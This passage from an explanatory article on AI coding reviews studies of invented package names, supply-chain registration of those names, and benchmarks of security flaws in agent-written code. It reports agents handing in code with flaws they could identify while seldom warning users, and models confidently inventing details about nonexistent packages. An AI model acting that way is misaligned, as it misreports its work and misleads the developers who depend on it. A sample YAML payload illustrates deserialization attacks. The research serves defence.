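| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

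GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it declined, or returned no usable code, on 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained one.

Most of the correction concerns correct code that Churilov had first counted as wrong. A developer installs a package, and the program then loads a module from it, which can have a different name. To extract tables from PDF files in Python, for example, a developer installs `tabula-py` but writes `import tabula`. The earlier versions treated every name in an import line as a package name, so they counted a valid import as an invention if no package had that name. For Haiku 4.5, this error accounts for 189 of the 296 mentions that version 4 removed. Another 51 referred to packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from an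 outdated list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept.

For the new version, Churilov queried each live registry in two ways, in two rounds on consecutive days. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name still counts as invented if someone registered it afterwards. The number of names that all five models invent fell to 104. The published number was 127, but this was a miscount, since the stored data contained 139. Of the 35 names that dropped out of those 139, 26 had come only from correct import lines.

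Some errors remain. The table that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so some correct imports probably still count as inventions, which would inflate the rates. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates.

Differences of a point or so between the two studies mean little, because the studies collected names differently. Most of the 2024 names came from asking a model to list packages, whereas Churilov took names from the answers themselves. Churilov concludes that the best model of 2026 is level with the best of 2024, comparing Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But 3.59% is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, and its counts for both languages together give about 3.8%. Haiku did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.4% against 3.6%) and better in JavaScript (2.0% against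 4.0%).

The 2024 rates may also be too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that Python comes with built-in modules such as `math`, which don't need installing. If a model lists `math` among the packages a program needs, a comparison with PyPI wrongly marks it as invented. In their tests of eight small open-weight models, this mistake raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov looked for the same mistake and found no built-in modules among the names.

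Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, based on a single open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Djire and colleagues tested models with one to eight billion parameters, several of them more than two years old, and asked them to recommend packages in four languages. Even after the correction for built-in modules, between 16% and 48% of the recommended packages did not exist. So a developer who runs a small model on a laptop still faces roughly the 2024 rates.

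### Names that come back

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names a model reliably repeats by running the same prompt a few times.

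In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had produced. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the times that a model wrote an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). Anyone who registered all 104 could reach users of four competing providers.

The registries' own rules prevent some of these registrations. Of the 104 names, 16 are npm names, and four of those are in a namespace that belongs to the Ember project. The security company Socket judged that anyone could register the other 12. PyPI bans certain names and treats some spelling variants as identical. Its security team reported that 41 of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list were still available.

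Churilov suggests that different models share these names because they learned from the same tutorials, many of which refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. This is partly chance, since PyPI alone has about 857,000 names.

An accident let Churilov test whether attackers watch for such lists. On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in confidence, and the next day accidentally posted it in a public repository, where it stayed until November. Churilov compared 87 published names with 101 similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. If attackers had been looking, they should have registered the published names more often, but nobody had registered any of them, while two of the unpublished names were taken. The test could have missed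 a moderate effect, because it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%. The archived copy of the list also had just 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of attacks could be anywhere from one to 23.

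The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware, even though the registries had already removed those packages. On npm, a placeholder now occupies each name. The overlap does not show that the attackers had copied a model. Criminals were registering misspellings of popular packages long before language models wrote code, and a model can make the same spelling mistakes as a person.

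### When the question contains the false name

In these measurements the model made up the name, but a developer can also supply a nonexistent one, perhaps from a colleague, an old document or another chatbot. Many of the impossible requests in Dasu and colleagues' study were of this kind. The models went along with 94% of the requests that named a nonexistent npm package, 87% of those for Rust and 63% of those for Python. They went along with only 14% of the requests that misspelled a real package's name, where the name looked wrong.

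Larger models did little better. The five largest still wrote code for 85% of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages. When asked about a nonexistent package for loading settings from a file, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a tip about keeping passwords out of shared code. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate in that study, described a nonexistent package for cleaning up web content as a Microsoft product, so a developer who believes it has less reason to look the package up.

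The wording of the request also mattered. Across all the impossible requests, the models invented something 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the user claimed to be learning the language. Models are apparently more likely to invent something when a request sounds routine. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that they could have fulfilled.

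Djire and colleagues found the same weakness in small models. They collected 2,000 names that various models had invented and told each model to install and use them. On ordinary prompts, Mistral 7B had been the most reliable of the eight, inventing 8% to 25% of its packages, depending on the language. With a false name in the prompt, the rate rose to 47% to 77%. A low rate in a study like Churilov's therefore offers little protection once a false name is in circulation.

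### What a successful lookup proves

The obvious precaution is to look up every name in the registry before installing it. Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of what that achieves. Real packages always pass the lookup, and about 1.1% of the invented names would have passed it after six months. In the odds formula for a passed check, that gives

```
real or invented?         P(pass | real) / P(pass | invented)      = 1 / 0.011 ≈ 91
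harmless or malicious?    P(pass | harmless) / P(pass | malicious) = 1 / 1     = 1
```

According to the first line, a successful lookup multiplies the odds that the model named a real package by about 91, which makes it far stronger evidence than a successful compile. But the names the lookup rejects were harmless, since trying to install them would have produced an error anyway. Every malicious package still in the registry passes, so a successful lookup is no evidence that a package is safe to install.

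About 4.4% of the package mentions in Churilov's data were invented. If 1.1% of those lead to a package that someone has since registered, the lookup lets through roughly one mention in 2,000. Most of these may be harmless, but the share could grow, because registering a name is free and a registered name stays taken. Spracklen and colleagues reject the lookup as a defence because an attacker can immediately publish a package under the invented name, which adds it to the list of valid names.

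Churilov describes a newer method by Spracklen's group that trains a model to stop inventing package names and uses the registry to decide which names are valid. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by registering an invented name before the training, so that the model learns the name is correct.

A lookup can also find the wrong package without any attacker being involved. A developer who sees `import tabula` in a program may reasonably type `pip install tabula`. The command works, but the program needs `tabula-py`, which is a different package, so it fails later when it calls a function that `tabula` does not have. One of Dasu and colleagues' models made the same kind of error when it recommended `pywfm` for oscilloscope files.

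In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm. Someone who searches the web for one of these names will find a real project with documentation, but for the wrong language.

When the models Dasu and colleagues studied accepted a nonexistent package, tool or language feature, 18% of the resulting inventions were in comments or explanations that accompanied ordinary working code. In those cases, the working code contained no invented name to look up.

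### Defences before the install command

Several defences try to stop the model from writing false package names. In the simplest, retrieval, software searches a database of real packages for descriptions that fit the task and adds the closest matches to the prompt. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, retrieval cut the share of package names that were invented from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama 7B, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B.

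Djire and colleagues tested retrieval as a defence on their eight small models and found that its effect depended heavily on the language. The average share of invented package names fell from 22% to 11% in Python and from 38% to 13% in Rust, but rose from 23% to 36% in JavaScript. They suspect the JavaScript database or the search settings caused the rise. Because retrieval can make the problem worse, it needs testing in each language before anyone relies on it.

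Another option is to ask the model whether the packages it has named exist, and to have it try again if it answers no. This works only for models that can distinguish real packages from invented ones. CodeLlama 7B labeled nearly every name it was shown as real, and the share of its package names that were invented fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%.

When the prompt itself contained a false name, retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language that Djire and colleagues tried. Even so, no defence brought any model's rate below 55% in Ruby.

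Zheng and colleagues found that neither method was effective in Rust, which seems to contradict the large improvement that Djire and colleagues measured there. But Djire and colleagues asked models to list useful packages, while Zheng and colleagues asked them to write code. A list of real packages in the prompt may help a model more when it is choosing packages than when it is writing a program.

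Changing the model itself shows the same pattern. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, worked with three models of seven to eight billion parameters and prompts that regularly led them to invent package names. For each model, they found the five blocks of parameters that most affected whether it preferred invented names to real ones, then trained a small add-on for those blocks on 50 prompts. The training made the real names in the model's earlier answers more likely and the invented ones less likely, and penalised other changes in behaviour.

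On prompts the models had not seen in training, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44% to 15%. It fell from 33% to 22% when the edited models wrote install commands, but only from 26% to 23% when they wrote whole programs, which is what most developers use a coding model for.

A low share of invented names can also be misleading. Two of the rival methods in the same comparison reduced it to zero for Llama 3.1's install commands, but the altered model had almost stopped naming packages. Retraining can make a model worse at programming in general. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek Coder on answers without invented names, its share of invented names fell to 2.7%, but it solved 25% of standard programming problems, down from 51%.

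Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid text while the model is writing, can eliminate invented package names from install commands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, replaced the grammar with a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI. Their software acts only from `pip install` to the end of the line, where it permits only tokens that can still lead to a name on the list. None of the five models they tested could produce a nonexistent name in such a command, and the answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate.

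The zero follows from the design, so the experiment mainly shows that the method is fast enough to use. The method covers only install commands in chat answers, so a false name in an import line or a dependency file still gets through.

The package that replaces the invented one matters more. With PackMonitor on, CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages, up from 1,004. All of them existed, but the study did not measure whether they suited the task. The undated invoice had the same problem, because the record was valid but the date was false. Most invented names cause an error when the model is unconstrained, but under the constraint the command always names a package that exists, so the developer may get the wrong one without any warning.

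PackMonitor shares the lookup's weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly so that the model can use new packages, but each refresh also adds any packages that attackers have registered since the last one.

### Rules for what may be installed

An installer could check a package's age before installing it, whether a person or a model chose the name. An attacker has to see an invented name before registering it, so a package registered in response to a model's inventions must be newer than the model. In their experiments, Liu, Zhao and colleagues count a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. The same test at installation would have blocked all 25 packages in Churilov's data that appeared after a model had invented their names.

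The rule would prevent developers from installing any new package. It also grows weaker with time, because models of different generations can invent the same names. A package that an attacker registered in 2024 is older than the models of 2026, so the rule would allow it.

A milder version makes developers wait a few days or weeks before they can install a new package, which gives the registry time to find and remove malware. The right waiting period depends on how quickly registries do this. Churilov found one malicious package among the newly registered names but does not report how long it was available. An attacker can upload a harmless package first and add the malicious code once the waiting period is over, unless the rule applies to every new release.

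A company can be stricter by keeping a list of packages that someone has examined and having its installer refuse everything else. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than a full registry, but call it "blunt and reactive" because people have to keep verifying and updating it. PackMonitor can use an approved list in place of PyPI's, so the model recommends only packages the company already accepts.

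A name that passes this check deserves much more trust than one that merely exists, but how much more depends on how well someone examined the package. An approved list can also catch honest mix-ups. If a company has approved `tabula-py` but not `tabula`, the mistaken install command fails with an error again.

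## Code that works and is open to attack

A list of approved packages keeps unexamined ones out of a program, but it does not cover the code the model writes itself. That code may contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in C. A program asks how many items a shopping list should have, reads the number and reserves memory for that many. It works for 5 items or 50. But if a user types −1, the program stores it in a variable that cannot be negative, and it becomes a number above four billion. Attackers look for inputs like this, but a functional test could easily miss them because testers tend to choose the kind of input the program was built for.

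The study examined GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was then two months old. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete securely or insecurely, and asked for up to 25 completions of each. They repaired trivial faults, such as a missing brace, and discarded any completions that still did not compile. They then checked each remaining program for one specific weakness, using an automatic scanner where possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

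The researchers did not test whether the programs worked, and they designed the tasks to invite a mistake. The rate in published code appears lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate, with a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. Developers may have corrected some of the files before publishing them, and many files probably have no place for such a mistake.

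### Valid syntax in 99.9% of cases, secure code in 56%

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, has run a similar test on more than 100 models over several rounds. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Each task is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment that describes what the missing code should do. The model fills the gap without any instruction about security. Veracode compiles the result if the language requires it, then checks it with its own scanner, which examines the code without running it.

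The 11 models that Veracode tested in summer 2026 wrote valid code in 99.9% of cases, but 56% of their code was secure. The security rate in the first report in the series was 55%.

These numbers fit into the odds formula for a passed check. Eleven models and 80 tasks make 880 programs, of which about 495 were secure and 385 were not. Ten of the models had a perfect score for syntax and the other scored 99%, so only about one program failed. Even if that program was one of the insecure ones, the ratio is

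```
P(compiles | secure) / P(compiles | insecure)  =  1 / (384/385)  ≈  1.003
```

A successful compile therefore raises the chance that a program is secure from 56.25% to 56.31% at most.

The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode sells tools to find and fix these flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in a low security rate. Veracode also used its own scanner to determine what counted as a flaw. The company says it did not review the results by hand because it chose four weaknesses that the scanner judges very accurately. It did not test whether the code worked, although a manual check of a small sample found that very few programs were secure only because they left out what the task asked for. The models ran without the tools an agent would have for testing and revising its work.

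The average depends heavily on which weaknesses are tested. Across the whole series, models wrote secure code in 87% of the tasks involving encryption and 83% of those involving SQL injection, where a user's text becomes part of a database command. The rate was only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a user's text becomes part of a web page and the browser runs it, and 12% for log injection, where a line break in a user's text can create a false entry in the program's records. Testing only the first two weaknesses would have given an average of about 85%, and testing only the last two about 14%. The steady 56% shows that newer models have barely improved on this mix of tasks, but it is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is secure.

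### Testing the same program for function and security

Veracode's figures cannot show whether functional tests would have caught the insecure programs. Finding out requires running functional and security tests on the same code, which Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) did in October for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They started from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 came from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java software.

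Each vulnerability became three tasks, for a total of 450. In the smallest, the agent fills in the function that contained the flaw. In the second, it writes the whole file, and in the third it rebuilds all or part of the project's source code. The specification describes what the software should do and does not mention security. The agent can build and run the project, but it has no internet access and never sees the tests used to grade its work. Each vulnerability has an average of 11 functional tests and 7 security tests, which attack the running program in a known way and check whether the attack succeeds.

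The researchers also checked that the tests worked. The original, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the corrected code had to pass both. They then pasted the correction into the vulnerable code as comments, which a computer ignores, and required that version to fail the security tests too. Many of the tests they had inherited only searched the file for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by writing the right comment.

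| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

A user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would therefore accept a vulnerable program about three times out of four. The published counts also show how little the functional tests help to separate secure programs from insecure ones. Over all six agents, 614 attempts passed the security tests and 2,079 did not. Of the secure ones 574 also worked, as did 1,773 of the insecure ones:

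```
P(works | secure) / P(works | insecure)  =  (574/614) / (1,773/2,079)  ≈  1.10
```

Passing the functional tests raises the chance that a program is secure from 22.8% to 24.5%. For Kimi-K3, it lowers the chance slightly, from 18.3% to 18.0%. The calculation is rough, since some of the 40 programs that were secure but did not work may have resisted the attack only because they lacked the vulnerable feature.

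The low rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They favoured weaknesses from a list of the 25 most dangerous, and chose the hardest public vulnerabilities, ranked by the size of the project and of the fix. The 25%, like Veracode's 56%, is therefore not an estimate for everyday code. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max is one of the models tested. It also helped to write the specifications and tests, though it finished third.

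The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of the task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. At least one of the six agents succeeded on 44% of the tasks, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. But the 44% depends on picking the successful agent afterwards, and a user would not know in advance which agent's code to trust.

### A YAML parser that obeys the file

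One of the tasks involves a Java program that stores settings. Users can download their settings as an archive and upload it again later. The files inside are in YAML, a text format often used for configuration, and a typical line looks like this:

```yaml
timeout: 30
```

Wu and colleagues removed the file that handles exports and imports, and gave each agent a 208-line specification for a new one. The specification requires the program to parse each entry in an uploaded archive as YAML, but leaves the choice of parsing method to the agent.

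Kimi-K3 wrote the file in 207 lines and parsed the text with `new Yaml().load(text)`, a call to a common Java library called SnakeYAML. With its default settings, the library does more than read values. YAML allows tags, which say what type a value has, and the library responds to some tags by creating an object of whatever Java class they name. An attacker can therefore upload a line such as this one:

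```yaml
timeout: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
```

The line is valid YAML. A server that reads it creates a new file at the path in quotation marks. Other tags are more useful to an attacker, and in the security tests one of them made the server contact an outside address.

Kimi-K3 compiled its file with the rest of the program and wrote 27 checks of its own. While running them, it found that the program reported a corrupt archive as a successful import of zero entries. It fixed this and added more checks, and all 33 passed. The agent had tested damaged input but not hostile input. The program then passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests.

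A safe version differs by a few words:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)                        // creates the objects that tags name
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)   // rejects those tags
```

Both lines are correct Java, use a real package and return the same result for ordinary settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe parser and passed the same 14 functional tests. A tester has to upload a hostile tag to tell the two versions apart, and so must already know that such tags are dangerous.

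Like Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used an unsafe parser. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did too, but its file did not compile because it called `nextEntry()` instead of Java's `getNextEntry()`. So the compiler rejected one of the four unsafe files, but only because of an invented name, the kind of error that Willison considers least dangerous. With the name corrected, the file would have compiled with the unsafe parser still in it.

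### Checks in the code and rules outside it

The agents did far better against some kinds of attack than others. These are the results for all six together:

| Weakness | Works and is secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data, as with YAML | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 14.6% |
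| Making the server fetch forbidden material | 2.4% |
| Exposure of confidential information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where a programmer finds the information needed for the defence. For memory errors, that information is usually in the code itself. One task came from libheif, a library for reading image files. Some images in a file refer to other images, and the missing function had to follow these references until it reached an original. In a malformed file the list of references can be empty, and reading its first item then crashes the program. Five of the six agents checked for an empty list, as any careful programmer would, and nothing in the working notes of one of them, Qwen3.8-Max, suggests that it added the check to prevent an attack. The sixth, GPT-5.6-Sol, omitted the check, and its version crashed on every malformed file.

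At the bottom of the table, the defence depends on a rule that the code does not contain. The tool syft lists the components of software and prints its own settings in its reports. In one task, six agents had to write the part of the settings that holds a key and its password. The neighbouring parts allow all their values to appear in the reports. All six agents followed that convention, so the password also appeared, in documents that users of the tool publish. The fix is a small one, marking the two fields so that the program leaves them out when it prints. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program, saw the settings in the output and reported this as correct behaviour. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent expected the output that leaked the password.

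Another task came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server. The function fetches whatever a user-supplied address points to, which can be a file on the server's disk. All six agents wrote code that reads any file, including the server's list of user accounts. The official fix restricts the function to one directory. An agent cannot learn from the function it is writing whether a stranger may read a given file, because that depends on who will use the server and for what.

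Veracode explains its results in a similar way. The safe way to build a database query is the same wherever the data comes from, so a model can learn it as a pattern. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing which values an outsider controls, and that information may not be in a single function. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data will not remove. But Wu and colleagues' agents, which could read the rest of the project, reversed Veracode's order. They produced working and secure code in 31.5% of attempts on cross-site scripting and 19.4% on SQL injection. These figures rest on six and eight vulnerabilities, respectively, so the order could easily change. Still, they suggest that cross-site scripting is hard for a model mainly when it lacks access to the code that shows where the data comes from.

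### What a request for security changes

The original prompts had not asked for secure code, so Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of these agents, adding one sentence that asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, but only from 18.0% to 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share that worked, secure or not, changed by about three percentage points at most.

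For three of the four models, then, many of the flaws arose because the prompt didn't ask for secure code, not because the models lacked the knowledge to write it. A developer can add that request with almost no effort. Even with it, most tasks still ended without a secure program. The request helped most with the well-known dangers of unsafe data loading, file paths and memory errors, where the three models reached about 50%. Results remained among the lowest for information exposure and fetches from forbidden addresses, because a general request for security doesn't specify which data is confidential or which addresses are off limits.

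More specific advice helped less in an earlier test. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. The current version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers models from 2025. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code most often, solving 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure, even though its instructions included a general reminder about security.

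The researchers then tried two stronger measures. When the agent first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, the secure share rose to 14.5% but the working share fell to 50.0%. When they told it which weakness to avoid, the secure share reached 15.1% and the working share was 55.4%. The agent therefore usually failed to avoid a weakness even when told which one to avoid. Newer models may make better use of such advice, which would explain why one sentence of it helped more in the October study.

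In one SusVibes task, the agent's code had a flaw that can't be found by comparing outputs. The agent had to write the function that the web framework Django uses to check passwords at login. If an account has no usable password, the function should refuse the login, and the agent's version did so immediately. A secure version first performs a dummy calculation, so that every refusal takes about the same time. Without it, an attacker can measure the response times and work out which usernames exist.

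Some of the security tests in SusVibes may be too strict. Wu and colleagues found that one, from Django, checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, though a program could be secure without calling it. Zhao and colleagues say they reviewed all the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on one way of writing the solution. A few remaining errors would not change the finding that most working solutions are insecure, since 79% of them failed the security tests.

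### Why short functions come out better

Agents now do well on another benchmark, CWEval, which also has separate tests for function and security. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks, five times each. When the agent was told only to make sure that the code worked, 94.2% of its programs worked, and 86.7% both worked and were secure. About 92% of the working programs were secure, compared with 28% for the best agents in the October study.

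Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In one CWEval task, the program must redirect users only to addresses within `example.com`, and the security test tries `example.com.attacker.com`. The specification states the rule that this attack would break. In another, the program stores a value in the header of a web response, which is unsafe if the value contains a line break. Everything the programmer needs is in one short function, and the weakness is well known. The tasks in the October study, by contrast, come from flaws that developers of real software had overlooked, and the rule that would have prevented them is often not written anywhere.

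The amount of code differs too. By Wu and colleagues' count, a CWEval solution averages 10 lines, while their own smallest tasks require 155 and the largest 4,120. But writing more code did not consistently lower the share of programs that were both working and secure. When the agents in the October study rebuilt large parts of a project instead of one function, that share rose for three models, including GPT-5.6-Sol (from 20.0% to 30.7%), and fell for three. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design along with its flaw, whereas one that writes the whole module can choose a different design.

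The two studies also used different models, so part of the gap may come from Sonnet 5.5 itself. CWEval's tasks have been public since January 2025 and may have been included in a model's training data.

Short functions have this problem too. For six of the 48 tasks, none of the five attempts produced a secure program, so a developer who asked again would have received the same kind of flaw. An instruction to write secure code raised the share of programs that passed the security tests from 87.1% to 91.2%, but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that both worked and passed the security tests barely rose, to 87.9%.

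Al Mamun and Uddin show how the loss can happen with a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on the web-header task. Given descriptions of possible weaknesses, the model wrote a program that blocked line breaks but also rejected `en-US, en;q=0.9`, an ordinary way for a browser to list its user's languages. The program was secure but did not work. Even developers who care only about security need both kinds of test, because a program that does not work can still resist attack.

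### Flaws copied from the surrounding code

Agents usually add to existing projects, and they read the existing code first. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flaws in that code end up in the new code by giving agents the same task twice and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

In the more realistic of two experiments, the researchers took 20 known memory errors from five large C and C++ projects. For each error, they removed the surrounding code, described what it should do, and asked each agent to write it again. They also found code elsewhere in the same project that does something similar, which had the necessary safety check in one version of the project and lacked it in the other. Each agent made five attempts at every task, and the researchers then tested the code with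 an input known to trigger the original error.

All five agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure.

The other experiment measured how much the effect depends on the agent needing the old code. Three agents wrote 96 small web services in a folder that already held unrelated services. When the existing services were insecure, the share of correct and secure programs fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty folder. When they were secure, it rose by 4.4 points. When they had weaknesses that could not occur in the new service, the effect was small and inconsistent. The agents evidently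 copied particular solutions rather than writing less secure code in general.

The larger figure needs some caution because it comes from 20 tasks in places where a mistake was already known to be possible, and the only functional check was whether the project still compiled. But the two versions of each task differ only in the existing code, so the design gives strong evidence that this code caused the difference.

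Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow a project's style, as many developers do, widened the gap between the two versions of the C and C++ tasks to 39–55 points, depending on the agent. Warning them about bugs in the existing code, or making a general request for security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. When asked for security, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time if the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time if that code was not.

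The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable programs that three of the agents had written and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and 76.5% of the answers cited similarly flawed code in the project. These explanations may not describe what happened inside the model, but they fit the result of the experiment. But the agents seldom warned the user when they handed in their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra for none.

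It is therefore worth making a second request to review the finished code for bugs. The researchers fear that flaws could otherwise multiply, as each copy becomes an example for the next. Their experiments cover only one step of that process, so how fast it would happen in a real project is unknown.

### The missing human comparison

None of the benchmarks with hidden security tests were tested on human programmers, so they don't show whether people would have done any better. The tasks in SusVibes, and most of those in the October study, come from places where a developer once wrote vulnerable code. Developers failed on every one of those tasks, but only because the researchers selected the failures and left out the many occasions on which they wrote secure code.

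The same selection affects studies that compare people with machines. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare and Nagappan (2022) put Copilot in situations where C and C++ developers had introduced a flaw. Copilot repeated the flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the later correction 25% of the time, and they concluded that it was not as bad as the developers. A second group of developers might well have avoided many of those flaws too.

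Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, built 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. For each task, they restored the project to its state just before someone added a vulnerability and asked agents to make the same change. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. Agents therefore avoid some mistakes that people made, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often other people would have made them.

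The closest thing to a baseline is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which collected 787,562 ordinary functions written by people and had AI models write each one from its short description. Automatic scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions in Python and Java. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory errors. But the AI functions were only about half as long, the models had not seen the surrounding project, and the scanners did not test whether the code worked or whether an attack would succeed. Most of the models were also old. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers added later, still wrote code with security findings in about a third of 600 tasks, though they chose those tasks from a collection prone to problems.

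Counting flaws in real projects does not settle the matter either. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but a fair comparison with machines would also require knowing how much of the code people wrote and how difficult their part was.

It is therefore still unclear whether AI-written code is more or less secure than human code on comparable tasks. The odds calculated from the October study do not depend on the answer, because they compare secure and insecure programs written by the same agents. Both kinds passed the functional tests at nearly the same rate.

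## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A program can pass its functional tests and still be wrong on inputs nobody tried, as the `mean` function was. In their security study, Wu and colleagues counted a program as working if it passed its functional tests, and many developers apply the same standard before accepting a change.

The best evidence on how often wrong code passes its tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Coding agents submit patches (changes to existing code), which are graded by running the projects' own tests. Several research groups have since re-examined the patches that passed.

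Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from older research on automatic program repair, in which software altered a faulty program until its tests passed. In 2015 Martinez and colleagues examined 84 such patches by hand and found only 11 correct. Those repair tools could see the tests they had to pass, whereas the agents on SWE-bench cannot, so the agents' patches ought to be correct more often.

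### How the benchmark grades a patch

Each task begins with an issue, a message in which somebody reports a bug or asks for a change. The project's developers once resolved it with a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the project, which contained both a fix and tests for it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. When the agent has finished, the grading software adds the developers' tests and runs two sets of them, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes:

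1. tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed
2. tests that passed before and should still pass, to catch damage to other features

A patch passes only if it passes every test in both sets.

OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks in 2024 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The engineers were looking for faults that make a correct patch fail, and they did much less to catch tests so weak that a wrong patch passes.

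Weak tests are normal in a pull request. The developer has just written a fix and wants to confirm that it works, so a few typical inputs are enough. A benchmark needs stricter tests because it must also reject incorrect fixes that other people might write.

### Running the tests that the benchmark skips

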